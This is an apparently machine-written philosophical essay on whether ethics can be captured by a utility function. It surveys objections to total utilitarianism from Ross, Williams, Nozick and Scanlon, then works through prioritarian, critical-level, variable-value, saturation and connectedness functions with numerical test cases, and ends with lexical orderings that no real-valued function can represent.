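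Utilitarians usually reply that broken promises damage trust. If keeping the promise builds trust worth x and breaking it destroys trust worth y, the totals are 1,000 + x for keeping it and 1,001 − y for breaking it, so a utilitarian will normally keep it. Ross answered by making B's benefit larger. If it is 1,000 + x + y + z, then breaking the promise is worth 1,000 + x + z after we subtract the damage to trust, which is z more than keeping it. However small z is, the utilitarian has to break the promise. Ross also imagined two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Nobody else's trust is at stake, and he thought the duty to keep the promise remained.

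The algebra is correct but less decisive than it looks. If x and y are large, B's benefit has to be much larger than A's, which makes it less clear that we should keep the promise. Ross's example is most convincing where trust hardly matters, so the case of the dying men supports his view better than the equation does.

Ross listed seven kinds of duty: keeping our promises and telling the truth, making up for wrongs we have done, returning favours, seeing that happiness goes to those who merit it, helping others, improving ourselves and avoiding harm to people. He called these prima facie duties. Each counts in favour of an act and would settle the matter if nothing counted against the act. He did not claim that the list was complete or that there was a rule for ranking the duties when they conflict. He compared weighing them to judging the beauty of a whole poem when some of its qualities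 are beautiful and others are not.

Ross's list of duties includes helping others, and he agreed that we should do the most good when we have no special obligation to anyone. He objected that utilitarians kept this duty and dropped the rest, so they treat other people only as people we could benefit, even though someone may also be our creditor, friend or child.

Ross was arguing against G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall, who thought we should produce as much good as possible but that pleasure was not the only good. So a utilitarian can't answer him just by adding knowledge and beauty to the sum. In the promise case, the two outcomes might contain the same kinds of good, and Ross would still say the promise matters.

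### Whether to expect the truth to be simple

Ross thought it "more important that our theory fit the facts than that it be simple", and by the facts he meant what thoughtful people believe on reflection about right and wrong. Bernard Williams went further in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) and asked why anyone expected simplicity. If there is a truth about ethics, he wrote, it isn't clear why one or two concepts, such as duty or a good state of affairs, should be enough to describe it. We may need as many concepts as we find we need. Our ethical ideas come from a long tradition with many religious and social strands, so it would be surprising if they all reduced to one.

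That history explains why our ideas are varied, but some of the ideas we inherited could be mistaken. A utilitarian can accept Williams's account of where they came from and still propose to discard most of them. Williams saw that the real purpose of reducing them was to tell us how we ought to think, rather than to describe how we do. He replied that this project needs a justification, and that much moral philosophy had continued it mainly because it had been going on for a long time. This puts the burden of proof on the utilitarian, who may think that Harsanyi's theorem and the case for impartiality already meet it.

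In *Value Theory*, the philosopher Thomas Hurka makes a similar complaint about theories of what is good. He says that late twentieth-century philosophers tended to prefer theories that have few goods and make modest claims, but had no persuasive reason to. He doesn't object to unifying values where we can. For instance, we can still count knowledge and achievement as two goods while recognizing that both involve a match between a mind and the world. When we know something, our belief fits the world, and when we achieve something, we make the world fit our goal.

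Hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good and only pain bad, is simpler still, but Hurka thinks it ignores too much. At the end of his life Freud refused painkillers so he could think clearly. A hedonist has to call this a mistake unless the thinking brought Freud, or other people, enough pleasure to outweigh the pain. Hedonism also implies that a torturer's enjoyment makes the situation better than it would be if the torturer felt nothing.

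Smart was willing to accept something close to this. He imagined a universe with only one conscious being, who wrongly believes that others are in agony and delights in the thought. Smart judged this better than an empty universe, and better than one in which the being grieves over the imagined agony. He admitted that it was hard not to feel repugnance, but attributed the feeling to a kind of conditioning. Someone who got an electric shock whenever he tasted cheese would come to hate cheese, and we have similarly come to hate sadism because the sadists we know of do harm. This is a reasonable explanation of why we would dislike the deluded sadist even if his pleasure were good. But conditioning could equally well produce a correct feeling, so the explanation doesn't show whether our repugnance is mistaken.

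### Wholes and their parts

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore denied that the value of a whole must equal the sum of the values of its parts. For example, a beautiful object that nobody is aware of has little value or none. Awareness by itself isn't worth much either, since we are aware of many dull things. But awareness of a beautiful object is very valuable. If the object were worth 0 and the awareness 1, the two together might be worth 10. Moore called such wholes organic, and held that the parts keep whatever value they had before and the extra value belongs to the whole.

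Smart offered what he called a very rough analogy for how Mill and Moore differed over pleasure. In it, x is how pleasant a state of mind is, and y and z are its other qualities. Both formulas multiply terms for these qualities instead of adding them together. For Mill, the value of the state is like x × y × z, which is zero if there is no pleasure. For Moore, it is more like (x + 1) × y × z, which can be positive even when x is zero.

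Total utilitarianism adds up the welfare of different people, but it doesn't require each person's welfare to be a sum of its ingredients. We can work out how good someone's life is by multiplying the ingredients, or by any other method, and then add the result to everybody else's. Wholes that include more than one person are a bigger problem for the theory. If two people with a welfare of 50 each form a better whole than one at 95 and another at 6, the extra value isn't part of either person's welfare, so adding up their welfare leaves it out.

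### Contact with reality

The best-known example of a value that hedonists leave out comes from the experience machine, a thought experiment that the American philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974 and again in 1989. The machine can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. Once inside, you don't remember plugging in, so everything seems real. In the 1989 version, you must decide whether to plug in for the rest of your life, and other people have the same option, so nobody needs you to stay outside and help. If only experiences make a life go well, you should plug in.

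Most people decline to plug into the experience machine, and for decades philosophers took this to refute hedonism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that their refusal can't strictly prove hedonism false, because people could care about something that has no value in itself. The argument is better understood as an inference to the best explanation: so many people care about living in the real world because doing so is part of a good life.

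Several experiments have since weakened that explanation. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's 1974 scenario to first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 66 out of 79 (84 per cent) chose reality. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven used a shorter version, and 71 per cent chose reality. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of the people who turned down the machine in Weijers's study had ignored some part of the scenario. Some, for example, worried that the machine would break down.

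De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed Nozick's question. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in a machine all along and could now leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 per cent chose reality when they were told nothing about their real lives. When their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 13 per cent did, and when they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50 per cent did. De Brigard attributes the results to status quo bias, a tendency to prefer things as they are. People who read Nozick's original case believe they are already in the real world, so the same bias would make them stay there. He defends this view again in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he also mentions risk aversion.

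Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about somebody else. In an early version, 48 per cent of students (45 of 93) thought a stranger called Boris should connect to the machine. In another, which was also designed to remove any preference for the status quo, 60 per cent (75 of 124) thought so. Weijers concluded that answers to his least biased scenario give no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter.

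These results weaken Nozick's argument but do not reverse it. If De Brigard's students had cared only about their experiences and also disliked change, they would have had every reason to stay in the machine, yet about half were ready to leave without knowing what was outside. Some may have been curious or hoped for something better. The samples were also small, with only 24 people in the prison version. Another critic, Basil Smith, argued that De Brigard's scenarios treat personal relationships differently from Nozick's, which may make status quo bias look stronger than it is. And someone who would rather stay in a machine than go to prison may still value reality a good deal, but less than avoiding prison.

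A utilitarian can answer the experience machine objection without better surveys by counting contact with reality as part of welfare. If welfare consists in getting what we want, plugging into the machine is bad for most people, because they want to live in the real world. Hurka observes that on this view the machine would still be best for anyone who wanted it, which many philosophers can't accept. Those philosophers would have to count knowledge, achievement and real friendship as part of welfare whether or not a person wants them. Both accounts of welfare are compatible with total utilitarianism, though not with Bentham's simple form of it.

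Smart discussed a similar case before Nozick did. He imagined a man who does his full share of work every day and spends his evenings stimulating his own brain with electrodes. Smart thought the man would certainly be enjoying himself, but that calling him happy partly means approving of his way of life, and utilitarians could disagree about whether to approve. He didn't think the disagreement mattered much in practice, since poetry and mathematics lead to further pleasures in a way that cruder enjoyments don't. He conceded that this defence of the higher pleasures might fail "in a world made safe for electrode operators".

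### Fair distribution and Edgeworth's calculus

Nozick also invented the utility monster, a being that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Suppose there are 100 units of food to share between the monster and ten ordinary people. An ordinary person with y units has welfare ln y (the natural logarithm of y), and the monster with y units has welfare 90 × ln y. Each extra unit adds less welfare than the one before, both for the monster and for everyone else.

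| Division | Monster's welfare | Each ordinary person's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (about 9.1 units each) | 199 | 2.2 | 221 |
| Largest total (90 units for the monster, 1 for each person) | 405 | 0 | 405 |

With these numbers, the total is largest when the monster has 90 units, because only then would one more unit do the same good whoever received it. The ten others are left with lives that are neither good nor bad. Many people think this is unfair, but nothing in the sum can reflect that unfairness.

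Utilitarians can reply that the same reasoning usually favours equality. If everyone has the same capacity to benefit, equal shares give the largest total, and taking from the rich to give to the poor increases it. Parfit added that we can't really imagine a being whose life is millions of times better than ours, so we shouldn't trust our reactions to it. Both points are good, but a monster with ninety times our capacity is enough to reduce ten people to nothing, and the reply about equality works only if people's capacities don't differ greatly.

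Francis Edgeworth, the economist who measured happiness in just noticeable steps, believed that there were such differences between human beings. In the 1870s he set out to turn utilitarianism into an exact science. Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, gives his formula for a being's pleasure as

π = k(f(y) − f(β))

where y is the stimulus the being receives, β is the lowest level at which it feels any pleasure, and k is its capacity for pleasure. The function f rises more and more slowly. The monster example uses the same formula, with the logarithm for f and 1 for β.

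Edgeworth thought that k depended on how highly evolved a being was. In 1877 he wrote that sound utilitarians had never meant a gorilla to count for one. He still favoured equal shares then between classes of what he called "the modern Aryan races". Two years later, in *The Hedonical Calculus*, he went further, holding that people with more capacity for pleasure should have more means, and that education should go mainly to the most advanced classes. He added that some of the lower classes might have to give up happiness for the sake of the higher. He appealed to heredity to answer the objection that education produces such differences. On population, he concluded that people above a certain capacity should have as many children as possible and people below it none.

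The historian Peter Newman thought that Edgeworth had added eugenics to a harmless utilitarian scheme. Baccini argues that it was there from the beginning, in the assumption that capacities differ by nature. A utilitarian can answer that the assumption was false and the theory is not to blame. Edgeworth admitted that nobody could measure capacity for pleasure precisely, but he relied on the prejudices of his class rather than giving everyone equal weight, as Mill had.

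This is a fair defence of the formula, but it makes the wrongness of Edgeworth's programme depend entirely on how much pleasure people can feel. If he had been right about that, a utilitarian would have had no objection in principle to sacrificing the poor. Ross could still have objected by appealing to the duties of justice and of not harming people. Edgeworth did want the poorest to stay above zero, but none of his reasons was that the poor have a claim to anything. He argued that starving people do no work, that discontent leads to political instability, and that the pleasures of the favoured could not outweigh extreme privation. Baccini regards the political limit as brought in from outside the theory, though a utilitarian can count unrest among the consequences.

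### The separateness of persons

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls traced problems like this to a mistaken analogy. It makes sense for one person to put up with pain at the dentist today to avoid worse pain next year, because she is the one who benefits. Utilitarians apply the same reasoning to a whole society, where the people who suffer may not be the ones who benefit. Rawls concluded that utilitarians fail to take the distinction between persons seriously.

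The blog essay *Why I am not a utilitarian* (2011) gives the example of torturing a man called Bob to save a million people. The million would be much better off, but that wouldn't make the torture any less bad for Bob. The essay questions whether there is any point of view from which the world is simply better overall. Rejecting that idea entirely would go too far, since without it we couldn't explain why saving two strangers is better than saving one. The more plausible objection is that some losses are so large that small benefits to others can't outweigh them, however many people benefit.

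T. M. Scanlon gave the standard example in 1998. Jones is trapped under equipment in the transmitter room of a television station and receiving very painful electric shocks. We can free him at once only by interrupting a World Cup match that millions are watching. If we wait an hour for the match to end, his injuries will get no worse, but the shocks will continue. Suppose Jones would lose 10,000 units of welfare during that hour, and each viewer would lose a hundredth of a unit if we interrupted the match. With more than a million viewers, a utilitarian has to leave him there. Scanlon thought we should free him however many people are watching. Eliezer Yudkowsky published a more extreme case in 2007, a choice between fifty years of torture for one person and a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye for each of an unimaginably large number of people. Yudkowsky chose the torture, and *Why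 I am not a utilitarian* takes the other side.

The utilitarian's best reply uses the Pareto principle for gambles. Suppose N people are each about to get a speck in the eye, and we offer them a lottery instead, in which nobody gets a speck but one of them, chosen at random, is tortured. If N is large enough, the lottery is better for every one of them. People accept a far greater risk than one in N of a terrible accident when they drive to the shops for ice cream. So by the Pareto principle the lottery is better overall. We already know that it will end with one person being tortured, and if we are impartial it doesn't matter which one. It seems to follow that one person's torture is better than N specks.

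Someone who would free Jones has to reject a step in this argument. She could say that no chance of torture, however small, is worth taking to avoid a speck, but few people live that way. Rejecting the Pareto principle for gambles is more promising. She could argue that what would have been a good bet for Jones yesterday doesn't justify leaving him in agony today, when no viewer has a comparable complaint. But then she must sometimes prevent the result of a policy that was in everyone's interest when it began. Scanlon and the utilitarians disagree mainly about whether that is acceptable, and the question is much closer than the picture of Jones under the equipment makes it seem.

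### Rights

In a case that Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous, a surgeon has five patients who will die without new organs, and a healthy visitor whose organs would save them all. Five lives add more to total well-being than one, yet almost everyone thinks the surgeon must not kill the visitor. Ross would say that the duty not to harm people is more binding than the duty to help them.

A utilitarian will reply that people would stop going to hospitals if surgeons did this. The critic can then suppose that nobody will ever find out, much as Ross increased B's benefit to cancel out the damage to trust. A better utilitarian reply is that real surgeons can't be sure of keeping such a secret, and that a surgeon willing to kill for organs would do more harm than good over a career. We therefore have utilitarian reasons to train surgeons never to consider it, and to be horrified by one who does.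 This explains our reaction well, but utilitarianism still implies that in the imaginary case, where the secret is safe, killing the visitor would have the better result and would be right.

Some utilitarians avoid this by judging an act by whether it follows a rule that would do the most good if everyone followed it. Smart called this "rule worship". He argued that if we have the rule because it makes people happier, we have no reason to follow it when we know that breaking it would make them happier still. He preferred to judge each act by its own consequences, which is more consistent but loses the rule-utilitarian's protection for the visitor.

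In Smart and Williams, Williams imagines a small racial minority that does nobody any harm, and a majority so prejudiced that merely knowing about the minority makes people miserable. If we count that misery like any other, expelling the minority might increase total happiness, even if it were done openly. A utilitarian could refuse to count the misery because it rests on views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. Williams thought this reasonable, but utilitarians could then no longer boast that they take every kind of happiness and unhappiness into account. They would also have to ignore the distress anyone feels about doing what a utilitarian recommends.

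### Integrity

Williams described two such people. George is a chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more enthusiastically. Jim is a botanist who arrives in a South American town as soldiers are about to shoot twenty local people. As a guest's privilege, the captain offers to free the others if Jim shoots one of them himself. If Jim declines, the soldiers will kill all twenty. The prisoners are begging him to accept.

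A utilitarian will tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot. Williams allowed that Jim perhaps should shoot, but he objected that a utilitarian finds both answers obvious, because she considers only what will happen and not who will do it. If Jim refuses, she holds him as responsible for the twenty deaths as if he had caused them. Williams thought each of us is specially responsible for what we do, as opposed to what other people do. In his view, someone who has to drop his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans change the totals has lost his integrity.

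Utilitarians sometimes accuse a person in Jim's position of self-indulgence if he refuses, since he would be letting nineteen more people die to avoid killing one himself. Williams replied that this treats Jim's horror as an unpleasant feeling to weigh against the deaths, when Jim takes it as a sign that killing the man would be wrong. Calling Jim squeamish doesn't show that he is mistaken, but the prisoners' pleas are evidence that he is, and they don't depend on any utilitarian premise. George's case supports Williams better, because less is at stake and it is easier to believe that a man who hates these weapons may refuse to work on them even though somebody else will.

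A utilitarian can say that the world goes better when people have firm principles and stick to them. That would give George a good reason to have principles, but not to act on them when abandoning them would do more good. Adding integrity to the sum as one more thing to promote would not be enough either. If George's taking the job would save two other chemists from betraying their principles, such a theory would still require him to take it.

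## The case for a richer utility function

Someone can accept most of these objections and still want a utility function. On this view, total utilitarians have picked the wrong function and need one that gives weight to whatever the sum of welfare leaves out. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in 2012 that people should maximise the expected value of some function, because otherwise others can exploit them. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where she started, with less money. But he denied that the function has to be a sum of welfare. One person may prefer a trillion ecstatic superhumans to a trillion trillion subsistence farmers, and another may prefer the farmers. Nobody can exploit either of them in this way if each maximises the expected value of her own function.

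Armstrong was right that having a utility function does not commit someone to total utilitarianism. But Harsanyi's argument for adding up welfare relies on the Pareto principle and impartiality as well as consistency, and extending it to new people also requires separability and a critical level of zero. Anyone who proposes a different function therefore has to give up at least one of these assumptions. Most of the proposed alternatives keep consequentialism but change welfarism, the summing of welfare, or both.

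Suppose a hundred people live at welfare 100, and we can add either one person at −50, whose life is mostly torture, or a hundred people at +5, whose lives are modestly worth living. Adding the one person lowers total welfare by 50, while adding the hundred raises it by 500.

### Functions that count each person separately

Prioritarians, who favour the worse off, pass each person's welfare through a curve before adding:

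V = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

where g always rises but gets flatter. The economist Anthony Atkinson applied a well-known family of such curves to incomes in 1970. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, give it as g(z) = z^(1−ε)/(1−ε), where ε is any number from zero upwards except 1. At ε = 0 we simply add, at ε = ½ we add square roots (doubled, which makes no difference to the ranking), and as ε grows the poorest person comes to decide everything.

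Priority restores some concern for fair distribution. In the utility monster example, the largest total left ten people at zero and the monster at 405. If we add the square roots of each person's utility instead, that allocation scores about 20 and equal shares score about 29. In the test case, the hundred people at +5 still make things better and the tortured person still makes them worse.

But priority can favour what is worse for the only person affected. Suppose we measure welfare so that a gamble is as good for someone as its expected welfare. An even chance of 0 or 10 is then better for her than a certain 4. The average of the square roots is about 1.6 for the gamble and 2 for the certain 4, so a prioritarian who maximises expected value has to choose the 4 on her behalf. Priority also favours crowded worlds more than the total view does. With square roots, a life at 100 counts for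 only ten times as much as a life at 1, so a hundred billion people at 1 are as good as ten billion at 100. The total view required a trillion people at 1. Priority also doesn't justify rescuing Jones from the transmitter room if there are enough viewers, because their small losses together still outweigh his.

The critical-level view fixes the problem of crowded worlds differently, by counting a life at welfare w as w − α. This fits the thought that a drab life is no reason to create someone. If α is 10, the tortured person in the test case adds −50 − 10 = −60. Each of the hundred people at +5 adds 5 − 10 = −5, so together they add −500. On this view, it is therefore better to add the person who will be tortured than the hundred people whose lives are worth living. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion. It follows from any positive critical level,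 because enough lives just above zero add up to less than any one terrible life. In this case, thirteen people at +5 would be enough.

A defender could replace α with a range, say from 0 to 10, so that one addition is better than another only if it scores higher at every level in the range. At α = 0 the hundred people score +500 and the tortured person −50. At α = 10 the order reverses. Neither addition is then better than the other, so the defender no longer has to recommend torture. But she also can't say that torture is the worse option, which most people would want to say.

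### Functions that look at the whole population

Anyone who thinks that welfare is not the only good can add terms for the others:

V = W + kC

where W is total welfare, C might be the number of cultures that survive, and k is the value of a culture in units of welfare. Armstrong imagined a choice between saving 1,001 people and saving 1,000 who include the whole of the Awá, a tribe he put at 300. He left open whether the loss of a culture should decide the matter. With this function it does, provided that a culture is worth more than one person's life.

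The difficulty is choosing k, the value of a culture in units of welfare. If an average life contains 50 units and k is 5,000, we should let almost a hundred extra people die to save a culture. If k is 1, the culture hardly matters. Consistency alone doesn't determine k. Whatever k is, a large enough gain in welfare will outweigh the loss of every culture. A small gain to everybody may not outweigh the loss of one, so an outcome can be worse even though it is better for everyone. The function also isn't separable, because the value of a rescue can depend on people whom the rescuers can't affect. Rescuing 300 Awá, for example, saves a culture only if no other Awá live elsewhere.

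Thomas Hurka and Yew-Kwang Ng each proposed a different repair in the 1980s, now known as a variable-value view, on which extra lives have diminishing value:

V = Q × f(N)

One richer utility function values a population at V = Q × f(N), where Q is average welfare, N is the number of people, and f rises with N but levels off. Suppose f(N) = 1,000N/(N + 1,000), which never reaches 1,000. V is then close to total welfare for small populations and close to 1,000 times average welfare for very large ones. Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each score nearly 100,000, while no number of people with a welfare of 1 each can score more than 1,000. Flattening the total itself would not help, because populations would stay in the same order.

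The Sadistic Conclusion also follows from V in the test case. The original hundred people score about 9,091. Adding the tortured person lowers the score to 9,037, while adding the hundred people at +5 instead lowers it to 8,750, because the fall in the average outweighs the rise in numbers. The objection about the ancient Egyptians also applies, because once enough people have lived, whether a couple's child raises or lowers V depends on how well everyone else's life went.

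Perhaps an extra life adds less only when it resembles lives that already exist. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill compares a world of excellent and very different lives with an equally large one in which everyone is an exact copy of the first world's best-off person. The varied world seems better to him. But raising everyone in it to the level of its best-off member would produce the same welfare levels as in the world of copies. So if a gain that hurts nobody is always an improvement, and only the number of people at each welfare level matters, the world of copies must be better. MacAskill thinks the choice could become real if people learn to copy digital minds.

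His simplified model places nine kinds of life on a three-by-three grid. We divide a life's welfare equally between its own square and all the adjoining ones, including diagonals. A square with x units is worth x/(x + 1), which never reaches 1. Suffering goes on a second grid, whose value we subtract. A life at welfare 6 in the middle of the top row puts one unit into each of six squares. Each of those squares is worth ½, so the total value, V, is 3. Adding an exact copy of that life raises V to 4, but adding an equally good life in the middle of the bottom row instead raises it to 5. Lives barely worth living all belong to the central square and add nothing to the others, so their combined value never exceeds 1, however many there are.

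On this view a life worth living always adds something and a first life of torture always subtracts, so it gives the right answer in the test case. But it has a problem when squares fill up. Suppose each of the top six squares holds a million units, all from copies of one life. Reducing everyone's welfare by 99 per cent lowers V by about 0.0006, while a single new life at welfare 0.01 in the middle of the bottom row adds about 0.005. A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter raised this sort of objection, that one person's tiny pleasure could outweigh vast losses.

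MacAskill can reply that the curve should stay almost straight until there are astronomical numbers of near-copies, where our reactions are less reliable. That makes the example remote, but the same problem arises on the grid for suffering. Once there is enough suffering of one kind, adding more lowers the total value so little that creating one barely happy person can make up for it. He considers the difficulty with very bad worlds the strongest argument against his view. If we instead added up suffering without limit, a tiny chance of a vast amount of it could outweigh near-certain bliss.

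He is less worried about separability. If two populations affect different squares, their values add up, so the Egyptians would matter only to someone deciding whether to create people very like them. If exact replicas of Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, he thinks it would be natural to prefer something new. This answers the Egyptian example better than the average or variable-value views can.

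Someone who can't choose between these functions might combine several. Armstrong suggested scoring the worst available option 0 and the best 1 on each theory, then adding the scores, weighted by how much credence each theory deserves. Suppose the total and average views get equal weight, and the options are an empty world, ten people at 100, ten trillion at 60 or a quadrillion at 1. The ten trillion score 0.6 on both views, for a total of 1.2, beating the ten people (just over 1) and the quadrillion (1.01).

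The compromise's scores depend on what other options are available. If we could also have ten quadrillion people at 1, the ten trillion would score only 0.06 on the total view and 0.66 overall, so they would now rank below the ten people. A rule that lets an added option reverse the order of two others isn't maximising a single function of outcomes, so it loses the protection against exploitation that Armstrong began with.

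### Triage and strangers

Two other proposals from 2026 vary the weight a person's welfare gets. Hospitals usually give priority to the sickest, but in a disaster they may give scarce equipment to the patients most likely to survive. Echenique and colleagues designed a function that makes the same switch. In its simplest form, for welfare between 0 and 1,

V = (1 − V) × mean + V × minimum

V is on both sides of the equation because the level of social welfare determines how much weight the worst-off person gets. Solving for V gives V = mean/(1 + mean − minimum).

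Suppose two patients have survival chances of 40 and 50 per cent, and one ventilator would double the chances of whoever gets it. In a crisis, all the chances are half as large.

| | Weaker patient gets the ventilator | Stronger patient gets the ventilator |
|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 80% and 50%, V = 0.565 | 40% and 100%, V = 0.538 |
| Crisis | 40% and 25%, V = 0.302 | 20% and 50%, V = 0.304 |

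The ventilator goes to the weaker patient in normal times and to the stronger one in a crisis. No function in Atkinson's family can produce this switch, because halving everyone's welfare never changes the function's ranking of outcomes.

This rule is not separable, so the better division between two people can depend on how well off a third person is, even if the choice doesn't affect the third person. Suppose two people can have either 0.45 each or 0.2 and 0.8. If the third person is at 0.9, the equal division is better (0.52 to 0.44). If the third person is at 0.1, the unequal division is better (0.29 to 0.27). This may be acceptable for triage, since the state of the whole ward is supposed to matter. But Echenique and colleagues also give axioms for the opposite rule, which gives the worst off more priority as society gets poorer, and they cite governments that protected poor pupils during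 economic crises. Both rules are consistent, so choosing between them requires moral judgements about particular cases. The theorems also assume a fixed number of people, so they don't cover the test case.

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, sets out a theory of what an artificial mind has reason to care about and then extends it to people. An agent or community u should maximise

S = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + cₙwₙ

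where c measures how much of u's distinctive pattern (its memories, values and shared history) each individual carries. When several individuals carry the same piece of the pattern, they split the credit for it. Strangers carry only the generic part, such as a common language, so between them they can never get more credit than that part is worth. If M strangers at welfare w join N people at welfare h, and s is the generic part's share of the pattern, Hendrycks calculates that S changes by about

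M/(N + M) × s × (w − h)

This is negative whenever the newcomers are worse off than the existing members, since they take over some of the credit that used to go to happier people. Adding many barely happy strangers therefore makes things worse from the community's point of view, which is the result Hendrycks wants. But if s is 0.1 in the test case, the tortured person changes S by about −0.15 and the hundred people at +5 change it by −4.75, so limiting the value of strangers leads to the Sadistic Conclusion again. The function also gives up impartiality, which is the starting point of most arguments for adding up welfare. The newcomers' own community would weigh everyone differently, and the theory has no further ranking to settle the disagreement.

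| Function | Separable? | Better addition to a hundred people at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | Yes | A hundred at +5 |
| Priority | Yes | A hundred at +5 |
| Critical level of 10 | Yes | One at −50 |
| Welfare plus cultures | No | A hundred at +5, if no culture is lost |
| Variable value | No | One at −50 |
| Variety | No | A hundred at +5 |
| Triage rule | No | Not covered |
| Connectedness | No | One at −50 |

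A separable function can avoid the Sadistic Conclusion only if its critical level is zero, and then a large enough population of barely happy people ranks above any population of people with excellent lives. To escape that result, one must accept either the Sadistic Conclusion or a ranking that depends on unaffected people. Arrhenius proved impossibility theorems that reach similar results without assuming separability.

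### Whether every moral theory has a function

All these repairs change what makes an outcome good, but Ross and Williams objected that outcomes are not all that matters. Some philosophers answer that a utility function can include whatever else matters too. James Dreier, in a passage quoted in *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011), explained how to "consequentialise" a moral theory by taking whatever features of an act the theory treats as relevant and counting them among the act's consequences. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that this works for any plausible theory.

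If we subtract 50 for every broken promise, keeping the promise in Ross's example scores 1,000 and breaking it scores 1,001 − 50 = 951, so keeping it is better. *Consequentializing*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a harder case. Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. By this scoring, we subtract 100 for their two broken promises and only 50 for his, so Abe should break his, yet most people think he shouldn't. The usual solution is to give each agent a separate ranking of outcomes. If Abe subtracts 150 for each promise he breaks and 50 for each one someone else breaks, he should keep his promise. Separate rankings would also let George turn down the weapons job even if accepting it would save two other chemists from betraying their principles.

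We also think people are sometimes permitted to do less than the best. For example, you may take two painkillers for your own moderate pain, or give them to two strangers who need only one each. To permit either choice, some consequentialisers use two rankings, one based on the strangers' welfare and another that gives your own welfare ten times the weight of anyone else's. An act is permissible unless some alternative ranks higher on both. This leaves no single function to maximise, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the multiplier of ten arbitrary.

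Brown thinks the method has limits. He takes consequentialism to require a single ranking of possible worlds, on which an act is right exactly when it leads to the best available world, and he splits this requirement into three conditions. The first, agent neutrality, requires the same ranking for everyone, which rules out Abe's private one. The second excludes moral dilemmas, in which everything a person could do is wrong. If someone has finitely many options and we can rank them all, at least one comes top and is therefore right, so a theory that allows such dilemmas cannot be restated as one that maximises a ranking.

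Brown calls the third condition dominance. Roughly, if one outcome is right to choose and another is wrong, the second can't become right in a different choice where the first is still available. Many people's views break this rule. Suppose you could save a child, but only by losing both your arms. On these views, you may save the child or stand by. Now suppose you could save either one child or two, and would lose your arms either way. You may still stand by, but it would be wrong to save only one. Saving one child ranks level with standing by in the first case but below it in the second, so no single ranking fits both.

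A consequentialiser can answer each point. She can give every agent a ranking, and she can treat "saving one child when you could have saved two" as a different outcome from saving one when you could save only one. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* records that Dreier, Portmore and others claim only that the method covers every *plausible* theory, so they could also dismiss the theories Brown has in mind as implausible. But the more freedom she takes, the less it means to say that we should maximise the good. If "the good" is just a name for whatever right acts maximise, then, as Brown observes, the principle may amount to saying that an act is right if and only if it is right.

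Two theories can also agree about every act and disagree about why it is right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who thinks that murder is wrong because God forbids it. A consequentialiser can condemn the same acts by ranking every outcome in which the agent breaks one of the Ten Commandments below every outcome in which the agent doesn't. She would then say that murder is wrong because it leads to a lower-ranked outcome, and a believer could fairly reply that she copied the ranking from the commandments. According to *Going Algorithmic*, "deontologizers" promise to do the reverse and turn any consequentialist theory into an equivalent non-consequentialist one. So being able to rewrite a theory as a function is no evidence that the function explains why the theory's verdicts are right.

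A utility function explains something when a few general features determine it and it then gives answers in cases that nobody used to choose it. Someone who sums the square roots of welfare to deal with the utility monster must also count a hundred billion lives at welfare 1 as equal to ten billion at 100. She may regret that result, but it shows that her theory could be mistaken. If she instead adds a new term whenever she dislikes an answer, no case can count against her function, and it can't help her with a case she hasn't already judged.

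MacAskill's view falls between these extremes. The diminishing value it assigns to near-copies applies to many problems besides the one that prompted it. But he stipulates that barely happy lives can't fill the grid, and one of his defences of this is that the Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant. His independent defence is that some experiences, such as creative insight, don't come in barely pleasant forms. Critics can dispute this, because a life can contain plenty of creative insight and enough misery to leave it barely worth living.

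## The case that no utility function can hold all that matters

Each function in the last section gives an outcome a single real number. Real numbers lie along a line. Of any two, either one is larger or they are equal, and if x is larger than y and y is larger than z, then x is larger than z. If somebody's values don't let us place outcomes along such a line, no utility function can represent those values, however many terms it has.

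### Absolute priority

Rawls put equal basic liberties ahead of economic gains, so no increase in wealth could make up for a loss of liberty. Such a ranking is called lexical because it works like a dictionary, which sorts words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties. *Representation of a preference ordering by a numerical function* (Debreu, 1954) gives a lexical ordering as an example of a complete and consistent ranking that no utility function can represent.

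Dean gives a short proof in *Utility Maximization 2*. Suppose that liberty can have any level on a continuous scale, welfare is either 1 or 2, and some utility function ranks outcomes by liberty first and uses welfare to break ties.

1. At each level of liberty, utility is higher with welfare 2 than with welfare 1. So each level of liberty has its own gap on the number line, between those two utilities.
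2. More liberty is better whatever happens to welfare. The gap for a higher level of liberty therefore lies entirely above the gap for a lower one, and no two gaps overlap.
3. Between any two numbers there is a fraction, so we can pick a fraction from each gap. Every level of liberty now has a fraction of its own.
4. We can put all the fractions in a list, with a first, a second, a third and so on, but we can't list all the points on a continuous scale. There are too many levels of liberty for each to have its own fraction, so there is no such function.

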